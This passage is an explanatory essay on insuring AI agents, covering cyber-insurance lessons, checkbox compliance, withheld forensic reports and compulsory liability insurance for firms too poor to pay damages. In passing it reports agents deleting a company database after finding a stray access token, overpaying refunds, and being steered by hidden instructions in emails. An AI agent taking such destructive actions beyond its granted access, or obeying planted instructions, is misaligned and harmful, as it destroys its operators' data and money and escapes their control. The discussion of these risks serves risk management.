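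That last figure limits the discounts insurers can offer. If a safeguard prevents $100,000 of a company's expected losses and the insurer would have paid 28% of them, the insurer saves $28,000. If a reinsurer takes half of the premium and half of the claims, the insurer saves only $14,000. The company keeps the other $72,000, so it has a much stronger reason than its insurer to want the safeguard.

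On the other hand, low cover reduces moral hazard. A company that expects to bear 72% of its losses is unlikely to abandon its security because it bought a policy. Losses that insurance covers more fully may be an exception. For example, insured victims pay larger ransoms than similar uninsured ones. Cyber insurance may have changed companies' security less than its supporters hoped and less than the theory of moral hazard predicts.

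Trout and colleagues also cite estimates that insurance pays between 1% and 10% of all cyber losses. This is inconsistent with their statement that those losses reach tens of trillions of dollars. Even 1% of $10 trillion would be $100 billion, about six times the $16 billion that insurers collect. If insurers pay out half of that $16 billion, a share of 1% to 10% implies total losses of between $80 billion and $800 billion. By any of these figures, insurers don't pay most of the cost of poor security.

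### Where agents differ from company networks

The biggest difference is that AI agents cause many losses without an attacker. Criminals adapt when companies improve their defences, but an agent that deletes a database by mistake isn't responding to those defences. Past accidents should therefore be a better guide to future accidents than past attacks are to future attacks. Schwarcz and Wolff accept this in principle, but think AI is changing too quickly for past accidents to help much outside narrow, established uses.

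Preventing an accident also benefits society more clearly than preventing an attack does. Trout notes that better security at one company can make others more attractive targets. A separate backup at PocketOS, by contrast, would have saved its database without putting anyone else's at risk. But with forged invoices and hidden instructions in emails, the insurer again faces people who adapt.

Trout also argues that data on AI risks is easier to get than data on nuclear risks, because insurers can cheaply test an agent by attacking it, while nobody can safely push a nuclear power plant to failure. The argument is weaker when AI is compared with company networks. Security firms have long sold penetration tests, in which they try to break into a client's systems, and Trout and colleagues describe attack tests on agents as virtually identical. Yet cyber insurers mostly relied on questionnaires.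 AI insurers will have to make testing routine before competition gives them a reason to skip it.

Records of AI agents' mistakes may be easier to share than records of break-ins. A report on how an attacker entered a network could help the next attacker, but an agent's error rate on refunds reveals no passwords or customers' names. Trout and colleagues think this should make insurers more willing to pool their data. Developers may still object, since a published error rate could reduce their sales.

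AI changes quickly, which makes the insurer's job harder. Hardening systems and installing updates have been good advice for decades, so a cyber insurer could keep asking for them even as attackers changed their methods. Limits on what an agent can access may stay useful for as long, but if an insurer takes years to learn which filter works best, that filter may no longer be in use.

Most cyber cover is now in separate policies, so one team at an insurer can see the claims and learn from them. AI losses are scattered across more types of insurance, which Schwarcz and Wolff expect to slow insurers down because no single group of underwriters will build up the expertise. Separate AI policies would help if enough companies bought them.

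AI security may be no better understood than cybersecurity was in the early years of cyber insurance, but some of the problems look basic. Schwarcz and Wolff cite a 2025 IBM study in which 13% of companies reported a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those lacked proper access controls for their AI systems. They present this as a sign of how hard AI is to secure. It could also mean that requiring access controls is an obvious place for insurers to start. But the figure doesn't show how many companies without a breach also lacked these controls, so we can't tell from it how much the controls would help.

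Finally, most agents depend on models from a few suppliers. According to Trout and colleagues, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together supply more than 80% of the models that businesses use through paid connections. This makes it more likely that one fault will affect many policyholders at once, but it could also make safeguards easier to observe. Cyber insurers improved their checks partly by working with the big cloud companies, which could already see how customers had set up their systems. An AI insurer could learn about most of its customers' agents through agreements with three companies, if those companies and their customers agreed to share the data.

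## Meeting the requirement without becoming safer

A company can appear to meet an insurer's requirement without becoming safer, which is known as checkbox compliance. Data about customers' agents helps an insurer only if it shows how customers actually run them.

Suppose the retailer's insurer requires a human to approve every payment above $5,000. The retailer could hold the policy without getting the protection in five different ways:

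| What goes wrong | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| A false answer on the form | The retailer ticks "yes", but its agent pays every invoice by itself | Payment records without approvals |
| A true answer about a badly configured safeguard | The approval step looks at each payment separately, so the agent can pay a $20,000 invoice in five parts of $4,000 | A test with a large fake invoice |
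| A safeguard switched off after the policy starts | A manager turns off approval in July because staff have fallen behind | Monthly records or a surprise check |
| A working safeguard against the wrong risk | Staff read every payment carefully, but the agent deletes the order database | A list of everything the agent can do |
| A show of safety for outsiders | The retailer appoints an AI ethics board that has never changed how the agent works | Asking for a decision that the board changed |

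An insurer could detect the false answer most easily. It is harder to tell that the ethics board is ineffective, because it has real members, minutes and published principles. When the safeguard addresses the wrong risk, the retailer has done everything the insurer asked, and the mistake is the underwriter's. She could audit the approval step every week and still not notice the danger to the database.

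People sometimes give false answers on insurance forms without meaning to deceive the insurer. In *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh quotes a company's former head of information security, who reviewed the company's answers to about 40 questions on an insurance form. A colleague had answered "yes" without knowing the facts, thinking that was the expected answer. The security head changed the wrong answers to "no" and warned that the premium might rise. The insurer renewed the policy at a lower premium and never asked about the changes.

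### How Travelers voided a policy

Insurers sometimes check application forms after a loss. In March 2022, the president of International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Illinois, signed an application for cyber insurance and a statement about the company's use of multi-factor authentication. The policy began on 4 April, and ICS suffered a ransomware attack in May. Its insurer, Travelers, said it learned after the attack that the statement was wrong (Insurance Journal, 2022).

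Lawyers' summaries differ on how much ICS used multi-factor authentication. Taft's *Cyber Insurers Look To Rescind Policies After Large Claims* reports that Travelers found ICS wasn't using it when it applied. The law firm Browne Jacobson says Travelers found that ICS used it to protect its firewall but not its server. If Browne Jacobson is right, someone at ICS could have believed that "yes" was true. Gaps like this may also be why multi-factor authentication protects single accounts better than whole companies.

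Travelers sued in July to void the $1 million policy. Taft explains that Illinois law lets an insurer do this if the applicant meant to deceive it or if a false answer materially affected the risk, so an honest mistake can be enough. In August, ICS and Travelers jointly asked the court to declare the policy void from the beginning, with no cover for "any person or entity". The court entered judgment for Travelers, according to Lockton's *Travelers v. ICS underscores need to respond carefully to cyber insurance application*. Because ICS agreed, the court never had to decide whether the answer was false, or how much of a network multi-factor authentication must protect before a company can truthfully answer "yes".

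The lawsuit saved Travelers money but came too late to protect ICS. The attack was apparently the second on ICS in two years (Reed Smith, 2022), so the company was a good candidate for a check before the policy began. Testing its server in March could have exposed the gap two months before the attack.

### Why everyone accepts weak compliance

Brokers have little reason to look closely. They typically earn a commission when the retailer buys a policy, and a two-day test could delay or prevent the sale. The vast majority of the brokers Talesh interviewed didn't require clients to improve their security before agreeing to represent them.

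An insurer can lose a customer to a rival with a shorter form. One underwriter told Talesh that whenever another company entered the market, prices fell and "you scratch off another question". Schwarcz and Wolff expect brokers and clients to put the same pressure on AI insurers.

A developer may want the certificate more than the safeguards. Trout says AI insurance start-ups are growing because young developers need a safety certificate or proof of insurance to help reassure wary corporate customers. If those customers can't tell a hard test from an easy one, the developer gains as much from passing the easy one. An insurer that certifies an agent and also pays for its failures has more reason to keep the test hard than a certifier that only collects a fee, but the insurer also loses sales when developers fail the test.

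Weak compliance usually goes unnoticed because claims are rare. If 2% of retailers make a claim each year and the insurer checks answers only after a claim, about 90% of false answers will still be unchecked after five years.

Buyers also have reasons to turn down insurers' help with security. Many cyber policies come with prevention services, such as staff training and security scans, but Talesh's interviewees said that fewer than 10% of customers used them. One risk manager suspected that the insurer would use the findings against the company when it made a claim. A security specialist said that few customers use the services because they are basic, since a $20,000 premium can't pay for $120,000 of security work.

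### When companies aim at the measure

Having a safeguard can stop being a sign that a company is careful once insurers require it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable when people treat it as a target.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers with AI agents. Only 100 keep logs of what their agents do, and 80 of those read the logs every week. Companies that read their logs have a 2% chance of a large loss each year, and the others have a 6% chance. The insurer sees a loss rate of 2.8% among companies with logs and 6% among the rest. It concludes that logs cut losses by more than half, and makes keeping logs a condition of cover.

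Now all 1,000 companies keep logs, but only 150 read them. The loss rate among companies with logs rises to 5.4%, so an insurer that had priced its policies on the old figure would lose money. Logs used to be a good sign because most companies that kept them wanted to read them, but once the insurer requires them, having logs shows only that a company wanted insurance.

Human approval has the same weakness, and adding more measures doesn't necessarily fix it. If the insurer demands at least 30 seconds per decision, a reviewer can open the request and answer email until the time is up. If the insurer expects reviewers to reject 1% of payments, they can reject a few harmless ones and approve them an hour later. Their records would look better than those of a careful reviewer who works quickly and sees mostly good payments.

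### Research on symbolic compliance

Sociologists studied this problem in employment law long before insurers covered AI agents. Lauren Edelman, whose theory Talesh builds on, examined how American employers responded to vague civil rights laws. Employers adopted anti-discrimination policies and procedures, but managers interpreted these in ways that weakened the legal protections and left employers a lot of discretion. Judges then came to accept the existence of the procedures as evidence of fair treatment, without asking whether they worked.

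Something similar could happen if insurers ask vague questions about "AI governance". The retailer could write a policy document, appoint a committee and answer "yes". If a court later treated the document as evidence of reasonable care, the retailer would be less likely to lose a lawsuit, even though its agent was just as likely to cause harm. This would also save a liability insurer money, and Schwarcz and Wolff warn that AI insurers may require "symbolic safeguards" for this reason.

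Talesh conducted 70 interviews across the cyber insurance industry and attended eight of its conferences. He concluded that insurers act as symbolic regulators, meaning that their services make customers look responsible but do little for security. The interviews are good evidence about how insurers sell and check policies, but they don't measure whether insured companies suffer fewer breaches. Many of the quoted interviews also date from 2019, before heavy ransomware losses led insurers to demand more from customers.

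The low use of prevention services is weak evidence against mandatory safeguards, because those services were optional. Talesh found that customers did regularly use the lawyers and investigators their insurers provided after a breach, when they needed help urgently and the insurer was paying for it. An AI insurer might therefore get more companies to adopt a safeguard by setting it up for them than by offering advice about it.

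### The reports that lawyers don't want written

An insurer could learn that it required the wrong safeguard by studying how each loss happened. In cyber insurance, the lawyers who manage the response to an incident often prevent this.

A company that discovers a breach typically calls a hotline listed in its insurance policy, which often connects it to a law firm the insurer has approved. The law firm then hires the technical investigators, partly to keep their findings secret. In American lawsuits each side can demand the other's documents, but the law protects some material prepared for legal advice or in expectation of a lawsuit. After a 2020 ruling against Capital One cast doubt on whether this protection covered investigators' reports, more lawyers began telling investigators not to write them.

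For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 people, including 23 lawyers who handle breaches. None of the lawyers encouraged a written final report in every case, and about half normally told investigators not to produce one. Lawyers were more willing to have a report written when the victim's security had been good, so the worst failures were the least likely to be documented.

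Insurers therefore learn little from the claims they pay. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023) reports that one of the largest US cyber insurers sees an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. The two papers use the same interviews, so they aren't independent evidence. Insurers mostly rely on phone calls with the lawyers, which one insurer compared to a game of telephone. An underwriter said that after the ransomware losses of 2020, the company rebuilt its underwriting model from personal understanding and "not from real data".

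Lawyers have a reasonable defence for avoiding written reports, because a report can help people sue the client, and the insurer would often have to pay for that lawsuit. Many lawyers told Schwarcz and colleagues that they could pass on security advice by speaking to the client, and some said that investigators' written recommendations were often boilerplate or a sales pitch. Investigators said that staff leave or forget what they were told, and that some advice, such as a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block, can't be given aloud. Woods and colleagues didn't measure whether companies without reports suffered more breaches later, so the size of the harm is unknown. But much of this secrecy probably protects nobody, because few cyber incidents lead to lawsuits.

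The same could happen with AI agents. Suppose the retailer's agent finds a stray access token and deletes the order database, as happened at PocketOS. An investigator recommends three fixes in writing, the retailer makes one, and the agent deletes the database again. A customer's lawyer could use the two fixes it skipped as evidence of negligence. If the investigator had written nothing, the retailer would be safer in court, but the underwriter might record only "database deleted" and keep asking about payment approvals.

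Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. One lawyer said some cyber insurers already ask for reports on claims in the millions. But these reports could expose customers to lawsuits, so Schwarcz and colleagues propose changing the law as well. Under their proposal, courts would protect the investigation itself, but companies would have to disclose certain evidence and findings about the incident.

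Trout also thinks the only real remedy is for governments to require transparency and clarify who is liable, and cites the success of breach notification laws. But those laws were a partial success at best, since the lawyers in these studies were working under them and they require companies to disclose only limited information.

Insurers could start without a new law by requesting reports on small incidents that are unlikely to reach court, as Woods and colleagues suggest. Many losses caused by agents would fit that description. For example, when an agent overpays refunds for six weeks, the retailer loses money, but the customers have no reason to sue.

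### Better checks and what they cost

Tests that score results are harder to satisfy on paper than questions about procedures. Planting 20 bad refund requests each quarter, as suggested earlier, would take the retailer's reviewers less than three hours a year at two minutes a request. It could reveal that the approval step doesn't exist, doesn't work or is switched off. But reviewers will learn to recognise the planted requests if they look alike, so someone has to keep writing different ones. And a test of refund approvals can't show whether the agent can delete the order database.

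Surprise audits catch companies that prepare only for the renewal date, but occasional audits deter them only if the penalty is large. The retailer pays a premium of $18,000 for its policy, and human approval costs it another $4,000 a year, so switching approval off for six months saves $2,000. If the insurer audits a tenth of its customers each year, on random days, it has a 5% chance of catching the retailer. Ignoring any extra losses the retailer would bear, the penalty would have to exceed $40,000 for the expected penalty to outweigh the savings. Few customers would sign a contract with a penalty of more than twice the premium. An auditor whom the retailer chooses and pays may also be reluctant to report a problem.

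Continuous data could show the change on the day it happens, but it would reduce privacy, and the insurer would need someone to read the data and act on it. Failing to act could be expensive. If the insurer learns in July that the retailer has switched off approval but keeps collecting premiums without objecting, a court might not let it refuse a September claim for that reason.

Checking at claim time is the cheapest option. An insurer with 1,000 customers and a 2% annual claim rate would check only about 20 a year. Whether this makes customers who never file a claim careful depends on what their managers expect. Suppose the retailer has a 2% chance each year of a $400,000 loss, of which the insurer would pay $315,000. If the insurer would always discover a missing approval step and refuse to pay, skipping the step would lose the retailer an average of $6,300 a year in insurance payments,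 more than the $4,000 the step costs. But a manager who thinks the chance of a loss is only 0.5% would expect to lose only $1,575 a year and would skip the step. The threat of refusal therefore works least well on managers who underestimate the danger, the ones an insurer most needs to influence.

### Whether insurers should refuse to pay

If insurers never refused claims, a company would lose nothing by giving false answers on its insurance application, and careful customers would pay for careless ones. But voiding a policy can hurt people who had no part in filling out the application.

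Suppose the retailer's agent crashes a competitor's website and the retailer owes $400,000. With valid cover, the insurer pays $315,000 and the retailer pays $85,000. But suppose the insurer voids the policy because of an answer the retailer gave, which the competitor never saw. If the retailer has only $150,000, the competitor loses the other $250,000.

Strict enforcement can also weaken an insurer's reason to prevent losses. If the insurer can collect premiums from everyone and look for customers' mistakes only when they file claims, it saves the cost of checking in advance and avoids paying some claims. Customers who expect this will be less willing to let the insurer examine their agents or to admit that a safeguard has failed.

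Milder penalties avoid some of these problems. Under the UK's Insurance Act 2015, if a business makes an honest or careless mistake on its application and the insurer would have charged more had it known the truth, the insurer can reduce the payout in proportion. If the retailer paid $18,000 but should have paid $24,000, the insurer would pay three quarters of the claim, or $236,250 instead of $315,000. The insurer can still void the policy if the false answers were deliberate or reckless.

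For harm to others, a contract could make the insurer pay the victim in full and then recover the money from the retailer. The insurer would bear the loss if the retailer couldn't repay it, so it would have a good reason to check the approval step before selling the policy. It would also charge more for the cover.

### The case for crude minimum requirements

Requirements can do some good even if many companies meet them only on paper. Trout wants AI insurers to "raise the floor" by making customers meet a robust safety standard before buying a policy. The Geneva Association (2026), an insurers' association, also recommends common basic security standards, though it concedes that cyber insurance is "still under-realised" as a way of governing risk. Both have an interest in a larger role for insurers, but the argument for common standards doesn't depend on that interest.

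In the logging example, 85% of the companies never read their logs. But the requirement raised the number that read them from 80 to 150, which reduced expected losses across all 1,000 customers from 56.8 a year to 54. If each loss costs $400,000, that saves about $1.1 million a year. The other 900 companies had to start keeping logs, so the requirement is worthwhile if logging costs each of them less than about $1,240 a year, even though most of the new logs go unread.

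Crude requirements therefore make the most sense for safeguards that are cheap and don't depend on anyone's attention. A daily refund limit that the payment company enforces takes minutes to set up, and it works just as well for a retailer that set it only to get the policy. If the insurer required human approval instead, the same retailer could spend $4,000 a year on staff who click "approve" without reading the requests.

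## Firms that cannot pay, and compulsory liability insurance

An insurer's requirements have no effect on a firm that doesn't buy insurance, and the firms least able to pay for the damage they could do have little reason to buy it. Economists call a firm judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay all the damages a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who risks owing $100,000. That person will treat the $100,000 liability like one of $30,000, because either would take everything they own.

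### Why a firm with little to lose skips the safeguard

Suppose a small company has $2 million in assets and runs an agent that has a 1% chance each year of doing $20 million of harm to other businesses. The expected harm is $200,000 a year. A safeguard costing $60,000 a year would halve the chance, reducing the expected harm by $100,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than its $2 million, so the safeguard would reduce its own expected loss only from $20,000 to $10,000 a year, and it won't pay $60,000 for that.

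The company has even less reason to buy insurance. If an insurer charged only what it expected to pay in claims, $20 million of cover would cost $200,000 a year. Nine tenths of that would pay for harm that the company could otherwise leave to its victims. Shavell shows that below a certain level of assets, even a firm that dislikes risk will buy no liability cover at all. Some start-ups buy it anyway because their customers ask for it, but customers have little reason to ask for cover for harm to other people.

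Suppose the law makes the company hold $20 million of cover. If the insurer cuts the premium from $200,000 to $100,000 for having the safeguard, the company buys it. If the insurer charges $200,000 either way, the safeguard saves the company nothing, so the company doesn't buy it. The law has then removed the company's small incentive to reduce the risk, since without insurance it would have paid $5,000 to halve it.

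| Company's insurance | What the safeguard saves the company | Does it pay $60,000? | Available to victims |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | No | $2 million |
| $1 million, premium reflects safeguard | $15,000 | No | $3 million |
| $10 million, premium reflects safeguard | $60,000 | Breaks even | $12 million |
| $20 million, premium reflects safeguard | $100,000 | Yes | $20 million |
| $20 million, flat premium | $0 | No | $20 million |

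(The table leaves out the insurer's own costs and the effect of the premium on the company's assets.)

With a $1 million minimum, the company would therefore still skip the safeguard, and its victims would still bear $17 million of the harm. In this example, the safeguard is worth buying only if the company has at least about $12 million at stake in cover and assets combined.

Compulsory cover also affects whether the company runs the agent at all. An agent that earns $150,000 a year isn't worth running, because the safeguard and the remaining expected harm together cost $160,000. The company would run it anyway if uninsured, but compulsory cover would make it stop, even at a flat premium. However, a flat premium would also stop the company from running an agent that earned $180,000, which is worth running with the safeguard in place.

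Shavell finds that the problem is less severe when the company is liable only if it was negligent, because a firm that takes reasonable care then escapes liability. Suppose a safeguard that halves the risk costs $15,000, and courts consider it reasonable care. Under strict liability the safeguard saves the company only $10,000, so the company doesn't adopt it, but under a negligence rule it saves the full $20,000, so the company does. The $60,000 safeguard is still too expensive under either rule. A negligence rule works only if companies know what courts will consider reasonable. Few precedents establish how careful developers have to be, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026).

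### Who is likely to be judgment-proof

Many companies that build agents are young and have little money. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) calls AI legal services a classic case of this, because early-stage companies with limited funds often provide them. These companies also tend to limit their liability in their terms of service, so a wronged customer may recover little even from a company that could pay.

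A richer company can make itself judgment-proof on purpose. A retailer could create a subsidiary with $50,000 in the bank and have it run the agent. Courts sometimes hold a parent company responsible for its subsidiary's debts, but victims can't count on it. Trout cites research on environmental liability as strong evidence that firms respond to limits on what they can lose. In one of these studies, Al Ringleb and Steven Wiggins found that small companies multiplied in hazardous industries as the threat of lawsuits grew.

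Individuals who run agents at home usually have less to lose than a company. Weil and colleagues also point out that terrorists who use AI to build weapons won't be deterred by damages they could never pay. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help with them, because liability policies generally don't cover deliberate harm.

Only a catastrophe would leave the largest AI companies unable to pay the damages they owe. Trout asks which of them could pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers cover for any one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could, though a large enough disaster would bankrupt even them. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. For OpenAI and Anthropic, it depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster. Trout used figures from mid-2025, so these answers may have changed.

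### Compulsory insurance or minimum assets

A government could instead let firms run risky agents only if they have enough money of their own. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares this rule with compulsory insurance.

In the example above, a firm with $12 million in assets has enough at stake to consider the safeguard, so requiring that amount would keep out firms that would skip the safeguard. But the requirement would also keep out the $2 million company, even if its agent earned $1 million a year, far more than the expected harm. Compulsory insurance would let that company keep operating if its premium covered the expected harm.

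Shavell proves that if insurers can observe how careful firms are, the best insurance requirement is better for society than the best asset requirement. If they can't, either requirement could be better. Compulsory insurance still makes firms pay for the expected harm, which discourages activities that aren't worth the risk. But it reduces care among the firms that continue those activities, which an asset requirement doesn't do.

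One of Shavell's examples shows how compulsory insurance can be better than an asset requirement even if the insurer can't observe care. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100 of harm, and nobody can make it safer. Two thirds of people would gain $5 from it and one third would gain $15, so only those who would gain $15 should take part. An asset requirement of $50 deters those who would gain $5, because they would lose that much on average in liability. But it also shuts out people who would gain $15 but have less than $50. Compulsory insurance costs $10, so it also deters those who would gain $5, but it lets in anyone who would gain $15 and can afford the premium.

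AI agents don't fit that example well, because a company can make an agent much safer by limiting its permissions or keeping separate backups. The case for compulsory insurance therefore depends heavily on whether insurers can check that companies take such precautions. It is strongest for agents whose worst losses depend on spending caps and access limits, which an insurer can check, and weaker when safety depends on whether staff read what they approve.

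In Shavell's model, as under the usual American rule, a firm's own assets count towards the required amount, which could preserve some incentive to take care when insurers can't observe it. With a $20 million requirement and a flat premium, the $2 million company would buy about $18.2 million of cover and keep $1.8 million of its own money at stake. The safeguard would then save it about $9,000 a year, compared with nothing under full insurance. However, victims would have to collect the $1.8 million from the company, which might have spent it by then.

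Lawmakers could also require a safeguard directly, such as a spending cap. If an insurer can verify the cap, a regulator probably can too. But the requirement wouldn't make the company pay for the harm that remains, so the company might still run an agent whose risks outweigh its benefits. Victims would also be no more likely to receive compensation.

### What a mandate has to specify

A law that simply told companies to "insure their AI" would leave most of the important decisions to insurers.

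Lawmakers would have to decide who must buy the insurance. Deployers control an agent's permissions, but there are many of them, and most would buy policies too small to give insurers much reason to inspect them closely. Model providers are few and easy to find, but they can't see every deployer's settings. A mandate could instead apply only to agents with dangerous powers, such as the ability to change other companies' systems.

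Compulsory insurance matters most when a firm harms people who aren't its customers. Shavell argues that financial requirements tend to be undesirable when the victims are customers, because customers who know the risks will pay more for a safer product. That argument is weaker for AI agents, because customers can't easily judge how safe an agent is.

The required coverage limit should depend on the harm the agent could do. A company whose agent can move at most $50,000 a week doesn't need the same limit as one whose agent maintains hospital software. The law also has to specify whether the limit applies to each accident or to the whole year. If an agent causes ten $2 million losses, a $5 million annual limit would run out during the third.

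Victims also need protection if the insurer voids the policy over a false answer on the application. The law could require the arrangement described earlier, in which the insurer pays the victims first and then pursues the company for the money.

It is less clear whether a company should be allowed to insure itself. A firm with $500 million can pay for a $20 million loss, so it already has reason to avoid one, and forcing it to buy cover would mostly add the insurer's costs. But a large company could meet the requirement through a captive, an insurer it owns, and so avoid the outside check that the requirement is meant to provide. Trout would therefore bar captives that insure only their parent company.

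Finally, somebody has to check that the cover exists and that the insurer can pay. Car owners need insurance to register their cars, but AI agents have no comparable registration system. Payment companies or model providers might ask for proof of insurance before giving an agent dangerous powers, and insurers could notify them if a policy lapsed.

### Trout's case for a narrow, deep mandate

Trout compares a poorly designed mandate for AI companies with a better one:

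| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Harms covered | A wide range, including small, frequent ones | Specific catastrophes |
| Minimum limit | About $100 million | About $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Widely allowed | None for failures of critical infrastructure or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm |
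| Eligible insurers | Almost any, including captives | Only insurers with strong financial ratings, and no captives that insure only their parent |

Trout expects several insurers to compete for business under the broad mandate, but to spread their attention over many customers and mostly wait for claims before working out the right price. They would exclude catastrophes if the law let them, and the largest companies would use their captive insurers. The mandate would therefore add little to what companies already do.

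Under the narrow mandate, an insurer would have billions at stake on a few customers. Waiting for claims to reveal the risks would be far too expensive, so it would have to study how a disaster could happen and what would prevent it. Ordinary insurers probably wouldn't sell such policies. Trout estimates from conversations with insurers that they would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover, and might not offer cover much above $500 million at all. Trout proposes that the developers form a mutual insurer, or that the government make insurers share the risk.

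Trout's employer, AIUC, sells policies to companies with AI agents, so it would probably gain more from the broad mandate Trout criticises than from the narrow one Trout prefers. That makes Trout's preference easier to trust.

But the narrow mandate wouldn't apply to the company with $2 million. A "shallow" limit of $100 million would be five times the harm its agent could do, so Trout's complaint about low limits doesn't apply either. The more relevant objection is that an insurer with thousands of small customers will rely on questionnaires and charge by revenue, as cyber insurers did. This is the flat premium that made the company less careful in the worked example. A mandate for deployers would therefore need to be limited to a few safeguards that insurers can check cheaply, and premiums would need to depend on those safeguards.

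### Insurers instead of hired auditors

In 2026 several American lawmakers backed private auditing of advanced AI. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) describes proposals for government to license independent verification organisations, which would certify that developers meet safety goals. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the House of Representatives in July, would require the largest developers to hire these organisations. Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot with up to five of them. Their certificates would help companies in court but would not fully protect them.

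Weil, a law professor, objects that developers would usually choose and pay their auditors. An auditor that wants repeat business has a reason to be lenient, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. The government could revoke the licences of lenient auditors, but it would need enough expertise to recognise them, and its lack of expertise was the reason for using private auditors.

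Weil would make developers buy liability insurance instead. The insurer could hire the same experts, or even the same auditing firm, but it would pay for harm they failed to foresee. The government would only have to set the minimum cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary insurance rules. Policies would last a year, and the insurer would have to reassess the risk for major changes, such as training a new frontier model or releasing one for anyone to download.

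Developers would still choose their insurer, but a lenient insurer would risk its own money, while a lenient auditor mainly risks its reputation. This is an advantage, but it only gives the insurer a reason to collect enough in total premiums to cover claims, which it could do without inspecting anyone. Cyber insurers also risked their own money, and for years they made a profit while asking few questions about security. Weil accepts that having money at stake isn't enough, and wants customers to bear a share of their losses and insurers to hold adequate capital. Those rules would help, but an insurer could follow both and still base premiums on a developer's revenue.

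The incentive also disappears for disasters that cost more than the insurer can pay. An insurer with $5 billion loses the same amount in a $10 billion disaster as in a $1 trillion one. Weil acknowledges that such an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and have the government monitor the most extreme risks.

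### Existing rules and recent bills

Nearly every US state requires car owners to carry liability insurance. Cohen and Dehejia found that most uninsured drivers stayed uninsured after states introduced this requirement, and that those who did buy cover may have driven less carefully. In 1986 Shavell noted that some states required drivers to buy cover against uninsured motorists, and that New Jersey and New York had funds to compensate victims who couldn't collect. A mandate for AI agents might need a similar fund, since an agent is easier to hide than a car.

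Rules for driverless cars offer a closer model. California requires companies that test them on public roads to show that they can pay $5 million, through insurance, a bond or self-insurance. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer compensate people injured by an insured car that was driving itself, so victims don't have to prove that the software was defective. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer.

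Weil and colleagues expect liability for crashes to move from drivers to manufacturers, which would weaken the case for making every driver buy insurance. The same could happen with agents that deployers can't adjust. But unlike a passenger in a driverless taxi, who has no control over how it drives, a company can decide to give its agent access to all of the company's files. Requiring only developers to insure would leave the risk from that decision uninsured.

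In October 2020 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose strict liability and compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. Its draft limited compensation to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and some other losses. Those limits would have made cover cheaper and easier to find. But for the agent that could do $20 million of harm to other businesses, they would have had much the same effect as the $1 million minimum in the table. The Commission left compulsory insurance out of its proposed AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew.

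*Acting with AI* (2026) reports that some European scholars still support compulsory cover and guarantee funds for autonomous systems whose risks are hard to assess. It warns that insurance could cause moral hazard unless liability also depends on factors such as whether the company verified the limits on its agent.

American states have so far concentrated on transparency and audits. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), by the start-up lobby group Engine, reports that Illinois passed a law requiring outside audits of the most advanced models from 2028. In August, the law firm Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) listed that law among four enacted measures on developers and deployers. Judging by their titles, all four concern safety, transparency or independent verification, and none is mainly about insurance.

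Federal politicians have shown more interest in liability. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks prefer existing liability law to new safety rules. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Democratic Representative Lori Trahan published a draft CLAIM Act in October 2026 that would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. Either approach would do more to deter Alphabet than a start-up with $2 million. Weil argues that Congress could add compulsory insurance by amending the FRONTIER Act, which already provides for licensed auditors and federal oversight.

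### Objections to compulsory insurance

Insurers may not offer the required cover, in which case a mandate would amount to a ban. CSIS says insurers are retreating from AI. Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any loss history, and that a requirement would create demand for policies that developers don't buy voluntarily. This argument is persuasive for moderate limits, since AIUC reports that it already offers up to $50 million, but less so for $2 billion, which Trout expects would require a new institution. A government could start with a limit that several insurers already offer and raise it as the market grows.

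Compulsory insurance could also turn insurers into licensing bodies. A company that no insurer accepted would have to shut down its agent, without the right to a hearing that it might have against a government agency. Competition helps, since a company rejected by one insurer can try others. But under Trout's preferred mandate, a single insurer would probably serve the whole market, so its refusal could stop a developer's work. Such an insurer should have to give reasons and allow appeals. States address a similar problem in car insurance by requiring insurers to share the drivers nobody wants to cover. This lets those drivers keep driving, but it also weakens the threat of refusal.

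Compulsory insurance could shut out small firms even if their agents are worth running. Trout reports that technology companies typically pay 0.3% to 3% of the limit for professional liability cover, so $20 million of cover would cost $60,000 to $600,000 a year. The $2 million company could easily afford the lower figure but not the higher one. Shavell notes that firms can sometimes borrow against future profits to pay their premiums, but a start-up with no revenue may find that difficult. A developer could help by buying one policy for all the small companies that use its agent.

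On the other hand, some firms should leave the market. Trout cites a study by Judson Boomhower of a rule that made Texas oil and gas producers post bonds against the cost of environmental damage. About 6% of producers left immediately. They were mostly small and more likely than others to have poor environmental records. Pollution, including groundwater contamination, then fell sharply. This is some of the best evidence that making judgment-proof firms put up money can reduce harm. However, it is easier for an inspector to check whether an old oil well has been plugged than whether staff read an agent's payment requests.

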